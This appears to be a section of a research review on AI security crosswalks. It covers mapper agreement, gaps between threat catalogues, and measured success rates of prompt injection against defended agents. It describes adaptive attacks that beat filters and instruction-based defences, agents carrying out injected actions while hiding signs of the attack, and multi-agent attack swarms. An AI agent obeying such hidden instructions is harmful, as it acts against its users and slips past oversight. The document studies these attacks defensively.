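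Each row labels every control it lists "direct" or "partial" and includes a note and a confidence rating. The row on Article 25, under which a company can become a provider by rebranding or substantially changing a system, lists four controls, all partial. According to the note, they don't cover the written agreements with suppliers that Article 25(4) requires, a gap that a link alone would not show.

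The row has a "high" confidence rating even though no control fully meets the duty, because the rating describes how sure Saxton is of the mapping, not how much the controls achieve, which the labels describe. Keeping these separate is good practice, because a mapper can be certain that a control is inadequate. Saxton gives the row on Article 6, which covers whether a system is high-risk, a medium rating and explains that classification is a legal judgement.

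The reviewer and the author are the same person, so nobody independent has checked the links. The page gives the dates once for the whole table, so if one row changes later, readers may not know which rows the latest check covered. "AI assistance" could mean anything from tidying sentences to proposing every link. The page also links to the Act as first published in 2024, which does not show whether the check took account of the July 2026 amendments. Adding the versions of both documents, the reviewer and the date to every row would fix most of this with little effort.

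Some crosswalks have overlapping authors, so a team should check who wrote each one before counting their agreement as independent evidence for a link. OWASP AI Exchange contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, and its founder, Rob van der Veer, is a co-editor in the European standards work. If the Exchange's guide and the finished standard connect the same attack to the same measure, both may reflect the same group's judgement. MITRE publishes ATLAS and SAFE-AI and supplied seven of the Cyber AI Profile's nine authors. These people are probably well qualified, and overlap is one way to keep documents consistent.

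## Studies that measure gaps between catalogues and agreement between mappers

Some published crosswalks share authors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a link is right. Researchers check more directly by comparing catalogues with one another, or with records of attacks, to find what each omits. They also have several people, or a person and a language model, do the same mapping separately, then count how many links match.

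### What the catalogues leave out

In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) compared ATLAS with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers choose categories before sorting the material, to classify 52 ATLAS case studies by OWASP risk.

Researchers found substantial but uneven alignment between ATLAS and OWASP's list, with three kinds of gap. ATLAS underrepresented some OWASP risks, OWASP's list did not cover what attackers do to prepare, and some vulnerabilities were specific to one type of data, such as images or sound.

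The gaps in modality and preparation come mostly from what OWASP set out to write. Its list covers applications built on language models, so it excludes stickers that fool a camera. Its entries are risks, so none describes an attacker training a proxy model before trying an evasion attack. A company that monitors only for OWASP's risks could overlook the stream of queries that such an attacker sends first.

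The shortage of ATLAS cases for some risks is harder to interpret. Attackers may rarely exploit those risks, victims may not notice or report the attacks, or nobody may have sent MITRE a suitable case. Misinformation, for instance, often needs no attacker, so a collection of attacks is unlikely to include it. A risk with no case study may still have a technique in ATLAS, since the matrix is much larger than the set of cases.

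In *From Models to Services* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues took the perspective of a company that rents a model over the internet. They defined six security goals for such a service and rated seven groups of frameworks against them, including OWASP's list, ATLAS, the NIST AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. They also coded 120 research papers, 50 of which propose defences.

One of their goals is to keep a service available and its costs bounded. OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, all list attacks that undermine this goal by using up computing resources. None of the 50 defences addresses these attacks. In one study that Zhou and colleagues cite, attackers hid decoy puzzles in web content, and reasoning models took up to 46 times as long to reach the same answers. Customers pay for the text a model generates, so such attacks can also increase their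 bills.

This is a gap in research, and practice may be better, because a company can set query limits and spending caps without anyone writing a paper about them. SAFE-AI recommends such limits. Zhou and colleagues found 53 papers on whether models follow their policies and instructions, but only five on availability and cost. The true imbalance is probably larger, because they took a representative sample of the first group but tried to collect every paper in the second.

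Zhou and colleagues' ratings of the frameworks are less firm than their counts. By their rule, a framework covers a goal if it lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and partly covers the goal if it deals with it only through general governance or a neighbouring category. Article 15 of the AI Act names poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks, which sounds concrete, but they rate the Act as partly covering the related goals because Articles 15 and 55 apply only to certain systems and models. The Act's limited scope is a sensible consideration, but it isn't part of their rule, so another reader who followed the rule could give a higher rating. A second author independently coded 30 of the 120 papers as a check, but Zhou and colleagues report no such check for the framework ratings.

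### Grading one's own taxonomy

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, claims wider coverage than ATLAS or OWASP. The taxonomy has nine domains divided into 53 specific threats. Huwyler tested it on 133 incidents recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that it covered all of them.

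Huwyler put 81 of the incidents (61%) under Misuse, 36 (27%) under Unreliable Outputs and seven (5%) under Supply Chain, which leaves nine for the other six domains. Misuse is very broad and includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. A taxonomy with only Misuse and Unreliable Outputs would have covered 88% of the incidents but given engineers almost no useful information.

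Huwyler did not sort the same incidents into ATLAS or OWASP, so there are no figures comparing the new taxonomy with either. The new taxonomy is wider in one sense, since it includes bias and the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. ATLAS leaves these out because they can occur without an attack.

The test also had little chance of failing. Huwyler had already used the AI Incident Database to rank threats while building the taxonomy, and reports no second coder. Some domains overlap, so two coders could disagree about every incident in the overlap and still both report 100%. For example, model extraction appears under both Adversarial and IP Threat, and a tampered open-source model could go under Poisoning or Supply Chain.

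Lambros and Wilson (2026) both help to lead the OWASP list, but the test in their *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* was fair because it could reveal gaps. A human reviewer sorted 1,200 incidents into 20 candidate entries or marked them as out of scope, and roughly 38% fitted none of the entries. A stricter test would fix the taxonomy first, then have outsiders sort new incidents.

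Huwyler maps Misuse, which includes prompt injection, to Govern 1.5 and Manage 2.3 in the NIST AI framework, and maps Privacy to Measure 2.7. In the doctored CV example, however, a prompt injection test supported Measure 2.7. Both mappings are defensible, but a company would collect different evidence depending on which one it used.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of decisions on which two people agree, but it overstates how consistent mappers are because most attacks and controls are unrelated. If two analysts separately consider the same 100 pairs of an attack and a control, and each links 20 of them, they agree on 60 pairs even if none of their links match.

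| | Analyst B links the pair | Analyst B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A links the pair | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Analyst A does not | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The analysts agree on 84 of the 100 pairs. If each had picked 20 pairs at random, they would on average have both linked four (20% of 20%) and both left out 64 (80% of 80%), agreeing on 68 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *AiCEF* (2022), on generating cybersecurity exercises, gives the formula as the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Here that is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

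By convention, researchers call kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". A weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that also works for more than two people.

Two tables can differ greatly even when kappa is respectable. If the analysts in the example each published a crosswalk, eight of the 20 rows in each would be missing from the other.

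### Agreement on conventional attacks

No published study appears to have asked two people to build the same AI crosswalk separately and measured how well they agreed. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) merges 154 items from the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI framework into 12 controls for road transport systems. Its software checks that every item traces to a control and back, but the paper leaves external validation out of scope. The nearest evidence comes from conventional security, where analysts assign ATT&CK codes to reports of attacks.

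In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two annotators labelled sentences with any of 211 techniques, then reviewed 981 sentences on which agreement was low. After this review, the average kappa was 0.68 across 114 techniques, and 49 of them (43%) were still below the target of 0.7. Annotators in *CTI2TTP* (2026) reached 0.76 before discussing their disagreements. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers reached a weighted kappa of 0.67 on 147 techniques, although their task was easier because they only judged existing labels.

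These figures are fairly good, but they mostly describe how people label a passage once they are looking at it. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), two annotators read the same report on a phishing campaign. One marked 22 passages and the other marked 19. They had 11 passages in common and gave the same label to eight of them. The published alpha for this report is 0.67, which seems to reflect only the 11 shared passages. Of the 30 passages that at least one annotator marked, they agreed fully on 27%.

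The annotators in *AnnoCTR* (2024) also chose rather different techniques. Across nine reports, their lists had an average F1 score of 54%, where 100% means two lists are identical. At that score, two people who each listed ten techniques would have five or six in common. Someone building a crosswalk faces the same decision when choosing which links to include, and NIST's advice to leave out tenuous links makes that decision partly subjective.

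Commercial products disagree too. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues studied security software whose makers label their detection rules with ATT&CK codes. They examined 37 threats for which at least two products had rules, and found that products covering the same technique did not consistently cover the same real threats.

The mappers in these studies had an advantage over people who map AI attacks. MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013, and its techniques have long descriptions and many examples. ATLAS is younger and changes monthly, and linking an attack to a law also requires legal interpretation. Agreement on AI crosswalks is therefore likely to be lower.

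### Agreement on which safeguards answer an attack

Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Your ATs to Ts*, come closest to a test of an AI crosswalk, although their subject is attacks on the software supply chain. They linked 203 ATT&CK techniques to 73 protective tasks drawn from ten frameworks. They regarded mapping as subjective, so they used four methods:

- They followed chains of existing crosswalks, for example from ATT&CK to SP 800-53, then to NIST's guidance on secure software development, then to the task list.
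- They asked a language model whether each task mitigates each technique.
- They matched the tasks to the mitigations that MITRE publishes for each technique.
- They read 106 reports on the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils attacks and noted which tasks counter the techniques involved.

Together the methods produced 4,458 different links, about 30% of all possible pairs. Krippendorff's alpha between the methods was 0.1, barely better than chance. Hamer and colleagues treated the methods as complementary and kept the 251 links that at least three methods produced. That left 109 of the 203 techniques with no linked task.

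Part of the disagreement probably comes from the chained crosswalks, because if one entry overlaps a second and the second overlaps a third, the first and third may not overlap. The chains were also hard to use, since only 17 of the 125 possible routes from ATT&CK to the task list had data at every step.

In August 2026 Hamer and colleagues extended the table to techniques that attackers had used in the three campaigns but that still had no task. Two researchers separately judged 437 candidate links that both the report reading and at least one other method had produced. They disagreed on 26, for a kappa of 0.85. The team accepted 79 of the 437 links, or 18%.

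The high kappa shows that two careful people can agree when they judge a prepared list against written definitions, but not that they would have drawn up the same list. The low acceptance rate is more troubling for anyone who compares crosswalks, because two methods had produced each of the 358 links that the researchers rejected. Finding the same link in two published tables is therefore modest support for it. The original 251 links were included because three methods had produced them, without this review, so some of them might also have been rejected.

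### Agreement about the law

Ruohonen, Kang and Ramadan (2025), in *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK's Mitigations*, compared 44 of MITRE's countermeasures for company networks with 12 groups of requirements in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Only three countermeasures had no match: threat intelligence, user training and a separate communication channel for use during incidents. Nothing in ATT&CK corresponded to the Act's requirements on minimising data, erasing data and coordinating the disclosure of vulnerabilities.

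The three mappers recorded only four disagreements over these links. But one of them made all the links, and the other two reviewed them. Reviewers tend to object only to clear mistakes, so this procedure produces fewer disagreements than separate mapping would. The mappers could also link each countermeasure to only one requirement. The reviewers raised five further disagreements about overlaps within each document, and Ruohonen and colleagues concluded that the one-link rule was too restrictive.

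In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested how people independently judge compliance with the AI Act. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. Each excerpt was meant to show compliance with one of Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15. Three members of a six-person team of lawyers, law graduates and law students scored each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

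The experts' alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one consistently harsh and the other consistently lenient. Without them, alpha rose to 0.786. Average disagreement was highest on Article 10, which concerns data, and Article 15. The largest single disagreement was over how a credit-scoring system managed risk under Article 9. One expert scored it 1 and the other two scored it 5.

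The experts were judging compliance, not building a crosswalk, but the result affects crosswalks too. Even if a row correctly names the evidence for Article 15 and a company collects all of it, two trained readers may still disagree about whether the company has met the duty. Assessors could disagree more or less over real documentation than over these short excerpts, because real documentation is longer and they can ask questions.

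### Language models as mappers

Mappers can use a language model to go through 170,000 pairs of techniques and controls, but its reliability varies widely between catalogue entries. Lambros and Wilson had three models vote on which OWASP entry each of 6,639 incidents belonged to, then estimated precision, the share of a category's labels that are correct. Precision was 93% for both prompt injection and supply chain. It was only 31% for hidden context exposure, the new name for system prompt leakage, because attackers often use an injection to expose the prompt and the models confused the two. It was 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses, a narrow category that resembles data poisoning.

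Lambros and Wilson also tested their classification on a separate set of 46 incidents involving agents, curated by another OWASP group, and it reproduced only 26% of the labels. The set is small, and its curators may have understood the categories differently, so the low agreement does not necessarily reflect model errors.

Mislabelling an attack technique can lead a security team to choose the wrong safeguards. In *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), researchers tested automatic methods that extract ATT&CK techniques from several reports on the same campaign. A third of the misclassifications were between techniques with similar meanings. When the researchers looked up the controls for the extracted techniques, the best method covered 77.1% of the correct ones.

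GPT-4o mini, the language model that Hamer and colleagues chose, gave the same answer as two researchers on 82% of 150 sample pairs. Very few pairs end up as links, so a program that always answered "no" might also have scored well. Kappa corrects for this, but Hamer and colleagues report only the percentage.

*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to propose links between security standards and a fixed program to check them. The program accepts a link only if both codes exist, the relationship type is permitted, and the link is consistent with NIST's published references. It flags anything else as a probable hallucination. This should catch invented codes reliably, but it also rejects correct links that NIST has not published. No official body has published a set of links from ATLAS to the AI Act for such a program to consult.

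The same lack of an answer key weakens most tests of accuracy. *SMSI* (2026) scored its own system against the mapping from ATT&CK to SP 800-53 by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which it treated as the truth. That mapping is carefully made, but the score can only show how closely the system's links match it. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of their own links with NIST's references and found that four matched exactly. They did not count the other three as errors, because those links pointed to controls in the same family. An auditor might be stricter, since controls in the same family can require different evidence.

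*AppSec Core* (2026) is a model of software security tasks linked to published standards. Its developers checked 138 links against outside references and found 42.8% agreement, compared with 8.7% when they shuffled the references at random. They acknowledge that one curator reviewed the links and that they have not measured agreement between raters.

On legal text, Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same excerpts as their experts. Weighted kappa between each model and the median expert ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The median smooths out individual quirks that lower the agreement between experts, so this result does not show that the model is better than the lawyers.

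Some models were also more lenient than the experts, although others, such as o3, were slightly harsher. The weakest model, o3 mini, gave a higher compliance score than the median expert on 54.2% of excerpts and a lower score on 1.7%. A company that used it to check its own documents would get reassurance too often. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but worsened its results on the other measures.

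These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are considerably stronger, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. However, better models will not supply the missing answer key. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a challenge in which models answer questions about the AI Act and must cite exact provisions, such as "Article 3.1". A similar test could measure agreement between mappers, which is currently assumed in AI crosswalks. It could give models and lawyers the same ATLAS techniques and ask each of them separately for the relevant paragraphs, with "none" as an allowed answer.

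### Attacks that no catalogue lists

Comparing two catalogues can reveal an attack that one of them omits, but not one that both omit. Ecologists solve a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If one catalogue listed 40 attacks and another 30, with 24 in common, the same arithmetic would put the total at 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The two catalogues would together list 46, so about four attacks would be missing from both.

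The method works only if the two lists were compiled independently, and attack catalogues are not. OWASP's 2026 list includes links to ATLAS, and both draw on much of the same published research. They therefore overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate of missing attacks too low. Close agreement between catalogues could come from near-complete coverage or from shared sources.

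Zhou and colleagues found a threat that all seven of their groups of frameworks largely miss. A company selling access to a model can quietly substitute a cheaper one, or bill for more text than the model processed. Several frameworks cover malicious components from suppliers, but none requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request or how much they should pay. A 2024 audit that Zhou and colleagues cite found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models produced outputs that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released.

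Such a model substitution could invalidate the evidence in an otherwise careful crosswalk. The provider of the CV-screening tool would support Measure 2.7 with a dated test report that names the model version. If the provider rents its model and the seller replaces it the following week, the report no longer describes the model that scores CVs, and none of these frameworks requires the seller to prove that the tested model is still in use.

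## Tests of whether mapped controls stop attacks

Even if two experts agree on every link in a crosswalk, the controls can still fail. For example, SAFE-AI links indirect prompt injection to SI-10, the control on input validation, but that link doesn't show how often a real filter catches a hidden instruction. Researchers measure this by attacking defended systems and counting how many attacks succeed.

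These tests calculate attack success rates in different ways. A rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that work. A rate per scenario is the share of test situations in which the attacker succeeds at least once within a set number of attempts, and it can be far higher. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.995^200).

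### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Developers have often tested defences on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. An automated attacker wrote candidate texts, scored them by how the defended system responded, and kept and revised the best ones. The researchers chose the search method that seemed most likely to beat each defence, and they also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

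Several of these defences are versions of controls that crosswalks commonly list. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for AI agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. It also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four filters, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Against a model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%.

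Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office notices or presented the attacker's task as a required step in the user's task. A filter could hardly flag them without also blocking a lot of legitimate text.

These figures do not predict real incidents, because the researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the filter tests, access to the filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally cannot see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But their results show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a control will stop a determined attacker.

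*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less to work with. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds and was told only how often it had worked. Against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate with PIGuard in place still rose from 0% on the fixed attacks to 28%, compared with 71% in another study of the same filter. The rates probably differ because the attackers had different information and budgets and the agents ran on different models, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker.

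Ma and colleagues also measured how the defences affected ordinary tasks. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, cut the share of these tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. A company could install such a filter and tick the SI-10 row while making its product much worse, and crosswalks rarely have a column for that effect.

### What the public competitions found

Researchers have also paid people to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a contest held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The agents had explicit policies to follow, such as not disclosing another patient's records, so the contest partly tested whether written instructions work as a control. Participants caused more than 62,000 violations, including repeated violations by every model. Attacks hidden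 in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest limited to indirect injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

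The contest also gives some evidence about output checks. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply met further conditions, which always included showing no sign of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the conditions in about 53% of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5%. A check that read only the final reply would probably have missed about half of Gemini's harmful actions and about 24% of Opus 4.5's. A check on the action itself would not depend on what the reply revealed.

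Layers of defence seem to help. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest in which about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which combined several defences. But the organisers deliberately made the later challenges harder, and some players may have run out of time, so the drop does not measure the effect of layering alone.

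### What changed with newer models

Models released in 2026 resist known attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a web browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Safeguards around models have also improved. When Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker, new safeguards cut the success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%.

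A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. According to VentureBeat, injections against Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. A company that used the coding result in a crosswalk row for a product that clicks through web pages would seriously underestimate the risk.

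The most encouraging case is a hobby project described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Strangers were invited to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret file. The assistant's only special protection was a short list of rules in its instructions. It received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the secret. This is evidence that a simple instruction can withstand attacks when a strong model follows it. But Irarrázaval did not test the assistant without the rules, so the model itself may explain most of the result. The assistant was also instructed not to reply to emails, and after about 500 of them it noted that it was probably part of a security exercise.

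Stronger attackers can undo part of this progress. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, let up to 16 AI agents share notes while they searched for a working injection. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker had a harmless goal unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a heart rate while the user was booking a tutor. Because the goals were harmless, the scenarios tested whether a model ignores outside instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model resisted every attempt.

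| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

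The same Gemini 3.8 Flash model resisted attacks in 73% of scenarios against one attacker and 34% against a stronger one. Test evidence in a crosswalk can therefore go out of date even when the product stays the same. For example, the provider of a CV-screening tool should retest it when better attack tools appear.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without their usual safeguards, so the table covers the models alone. In a smaller test with the safeguards on, their attack method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. That test used different scenarios, a different attacker and only 25 attempts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the safeguards. Companies can download and run the last three models in the table themselves. A company that does so without adding protections has very little defence against this kind of attacker.

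### Preventing manipulation and limiting the damage

Filters, instructions and special training are meant to stop an attacker from manipulating the model. Other controls restrict what the model can do if the attacker succeeds. In AI agents, a program outside the model usually does this by checking each action against a rule before it happens.

Ma and colleagues tested four such systems, including Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to them, and CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks untrusted data from reaching sensitive actions. On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive injections succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 33.4% with a filter called DataFilter and 7.7% with Progent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced the share of tasks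 completed by at most seven percentage points. Some of the researchers had helped to design defences in the comparison, so results from other groups would be valuable.

There is one small outside test of Progent, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), which ran it three times on a weak open model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool its rule-writing component succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues concede that this adaptive attack may have been poor, and they work for a company that builds similar tools. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

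The two approaches differ in the kind of evidence behind them as well as in the numbers. A filter has to recognise malicious text, and an instruction can be phrased in unlimited ways. Testers can only try a sample of those phrasings, so the rate they measure applies to the attacker they used.

A permission rule restricts the action itself, so if ordinary code enforces the rule, the wording of a hidden instruction makes no difference. A tester can read the rule, try the forbidden action directly and get a definite answer on whether it is blocked, without having to think of every wording an attacker might use.

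Such a rule still leaves gaps. An attacker may find a way to do harm through permitted actions, for example by getting the customer-service assistant to send a customer false information. The rule may also be wrong, or an attacker may manipulate a model that writes or interprets it. DRIFT, which includes a model as a judge, was the clearest case in the AutoDojo tests, where adaptive attacks more than doubled the attack success rate on all three main models, though it stayed below 10%. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most systems of this type mainly on fixed attacks, which is also how the filters got their misleading scores.

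Some tasks are also hard to restrict because the user wants outside content to determine what the agent does. Ma and colleagues found that with PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, but 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document listed. Permission systems did much better on such tasks, partly because they often allowed the agent only to read. Another option is to have a person approve each action, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without much thought.

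Permissions help least with the CV-screening tool, because its job is to give the scores that the attacker wants. Its provider has to rely more on prevention and on people checking the results, for example by reading a random sample of low-ranked CVs.

OWASP moved excessive agency up to third place in its 2026 list, which reflects the same concern with permissions. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, Constantin reports. Steve Wilson, who co-led the list, argues that the hardest problems now lie outside the model. He recommends read-only tools, requests made under the user's limited identity, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

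The experiments broadly support this advice, although Wilson also works for a security company. The ranking adds little independent evidence, because it rests mostly on expert opinion and the experts probably know the same research. The lower rank of output handling also does not show that developers have solved that problem.

A crosswalk should record what each control does. For indirect prompt injection, SI-10 and AC-6 (least privilege) could both get NIST's label "supports (example of)", which doesn't distinguish a filter that an adaptive attacker may beat from a permission limit that removes the action altogether. A column marked "prevents" or "limits damage" would be easy to add, and could help a team notice that every control it had chosen for an attack was a filter.

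### Tests attached to crosswalk entries

Some crosswalks now link their entries to tests. In the OWASP crosswalk, Guilherme Junior offers ready-made settings for Garak, PyRIT and LAAF, three tools that attack a model automatically, and matches their results to OWASP's risks. Companies upload these results to get beyond the web app's "Self-Assessed" label. These tests improve on a coverage score because a system can fail them.

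For LAAF, the guide lists a threshold for each stage of an attack, apparently the highest attack success rate that counts as a pass. Most thresholds are 0%, but one injection stage has 5% and the evasion stage has 10%. At 5% per attempt, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 independent attempts.

The guide also lists "compliance report evidence" as possible support for the top label, "Tool-Validated". The project's own script generates compliance reports from the crosswalk's mappings. If the app accepts those reports, a company could earn the label without running any attacks.

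LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, divides the ten risks in the 2025 OWASP list into 40 controls and attaches pass-or-fail evaluations to many of them. These evaluations vary considerably among the seven controls for prompt injection.

| Control | What the evaluation examines | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt instructions | Whether the prompt defines a role, sets limits and tells the model to ignore attempts to override it | Whether the model obeys |
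| Input filtering, output filtering and guardrail testing | Mainly how the model responds to crafted user inputs | Instructions hidden in emails or files, and which control did the work |
| Least privilege | Whether the tools are limited to what the workflow needs | Harm through permitted tools |
| Human approval | Whether the design includes approval steps | Whether people notice a bad request |
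| Adversarial testing | Whether an automated attacker can draw the application outside its purpose over several turns | Attacks outside the tool's library of strategies |

The first evaluation checks the text of an instruction, and the competitions showed that attackers can often get around written instructions. The second row uses one test for three controls. If the customer-service assistant passed it, all three rows could turn green even though nobody had sent the assistant a doctored email.

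LatticeFlow lists no evaluation for enforcing security controls outside the model, or for checking authorisation in the systems that an agent calls. These gaps are unfortunate because such controls limit damage and should be relatively easy to test with a definite answer. LatticeFlow tests rate limits in this way, by sending more requests than the system should allow and checking whether enough of them fail.

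One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a pass shows only that one version of a system, with specific settings, withstood specific attacks on a given day. If attacks fail in all 129 scenarios of a test, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but an adaptive attacker will try different ones.

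Fixed tests remain useful for catching changes that make a system worse, because the attacks are the same each time. They are less suited to comparing products. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that success rates vary between sessions, so an auditor may be unable to reproduce a reported figure. They suggest repeating the runs and using attacks relevant to the application. Attacks written for a banking chatbot would reveal little about a tool that reads CVs.

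A test result can support a crosswalk link only if it includes the version and settings tested, the number of attempts, what the attacker knew and could see, and the effect on honest users. Most of this fits in a short note beside the crosswalk row.

### Imperfect controls and appropriate measures

No security control is perfect, and Article 15 of the AI Act asks only for appropriate measures, so a successful attack in a laboratory does not prove a breach of the law. Anthropic's browser safeguards cut successful attacks by more than four fifths, which makes them worth having even though 1.4% of attacks still got through.

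The objection is right about perfection, but a provider still has to explain why its measures suit the risk. A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks does not explain this well, because researchers have publicly broken many defences with similar rates. A provider would also struggle to call a filter sufficient if a simple permission rule would have prevented the worst outcome. If the screening tool can open other applicants' files, for example, removing that access would be easier to justify than trusting the model to refuse.

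The test should also match a realistic attacker. A job applicant usually submits one CV per vacancy and never sees the score, so the 320 attempts in the DeepMind tests would overstate what most applicants could do. But an applicant could practise on a rented copy of a similar model. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A provider could reasonably decide to test its product with a few dozen attempts by an adaptive attacker, and write down why. An authority that disagreed with that number would still have something specific to assess.

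## Audits and interviews on checkbox compliance

Checkbox compliance means meeting the wording of a requirement without achieving the protection its writers wanted. Attack tests can show whether a control works, but an auditor may never see one. If the auditor reads a policy instead, a company can pass the audit with a control that fails.

### How a duty becomes a document

Checkbox compliance doesn't require dishonesty. It can result from a series of reasonable decisions, such as these by the provider of the CV-screening tool.

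| Step | In the example | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| A law sets a duty | Article 15(5) requires the tool to withstand attackers who exploit its vulnerabilities | Nothing yet |
| The compliance team picks a control | SI-10, input validation | Attacks that validation may miss, such as an instruction in ordinary black type |
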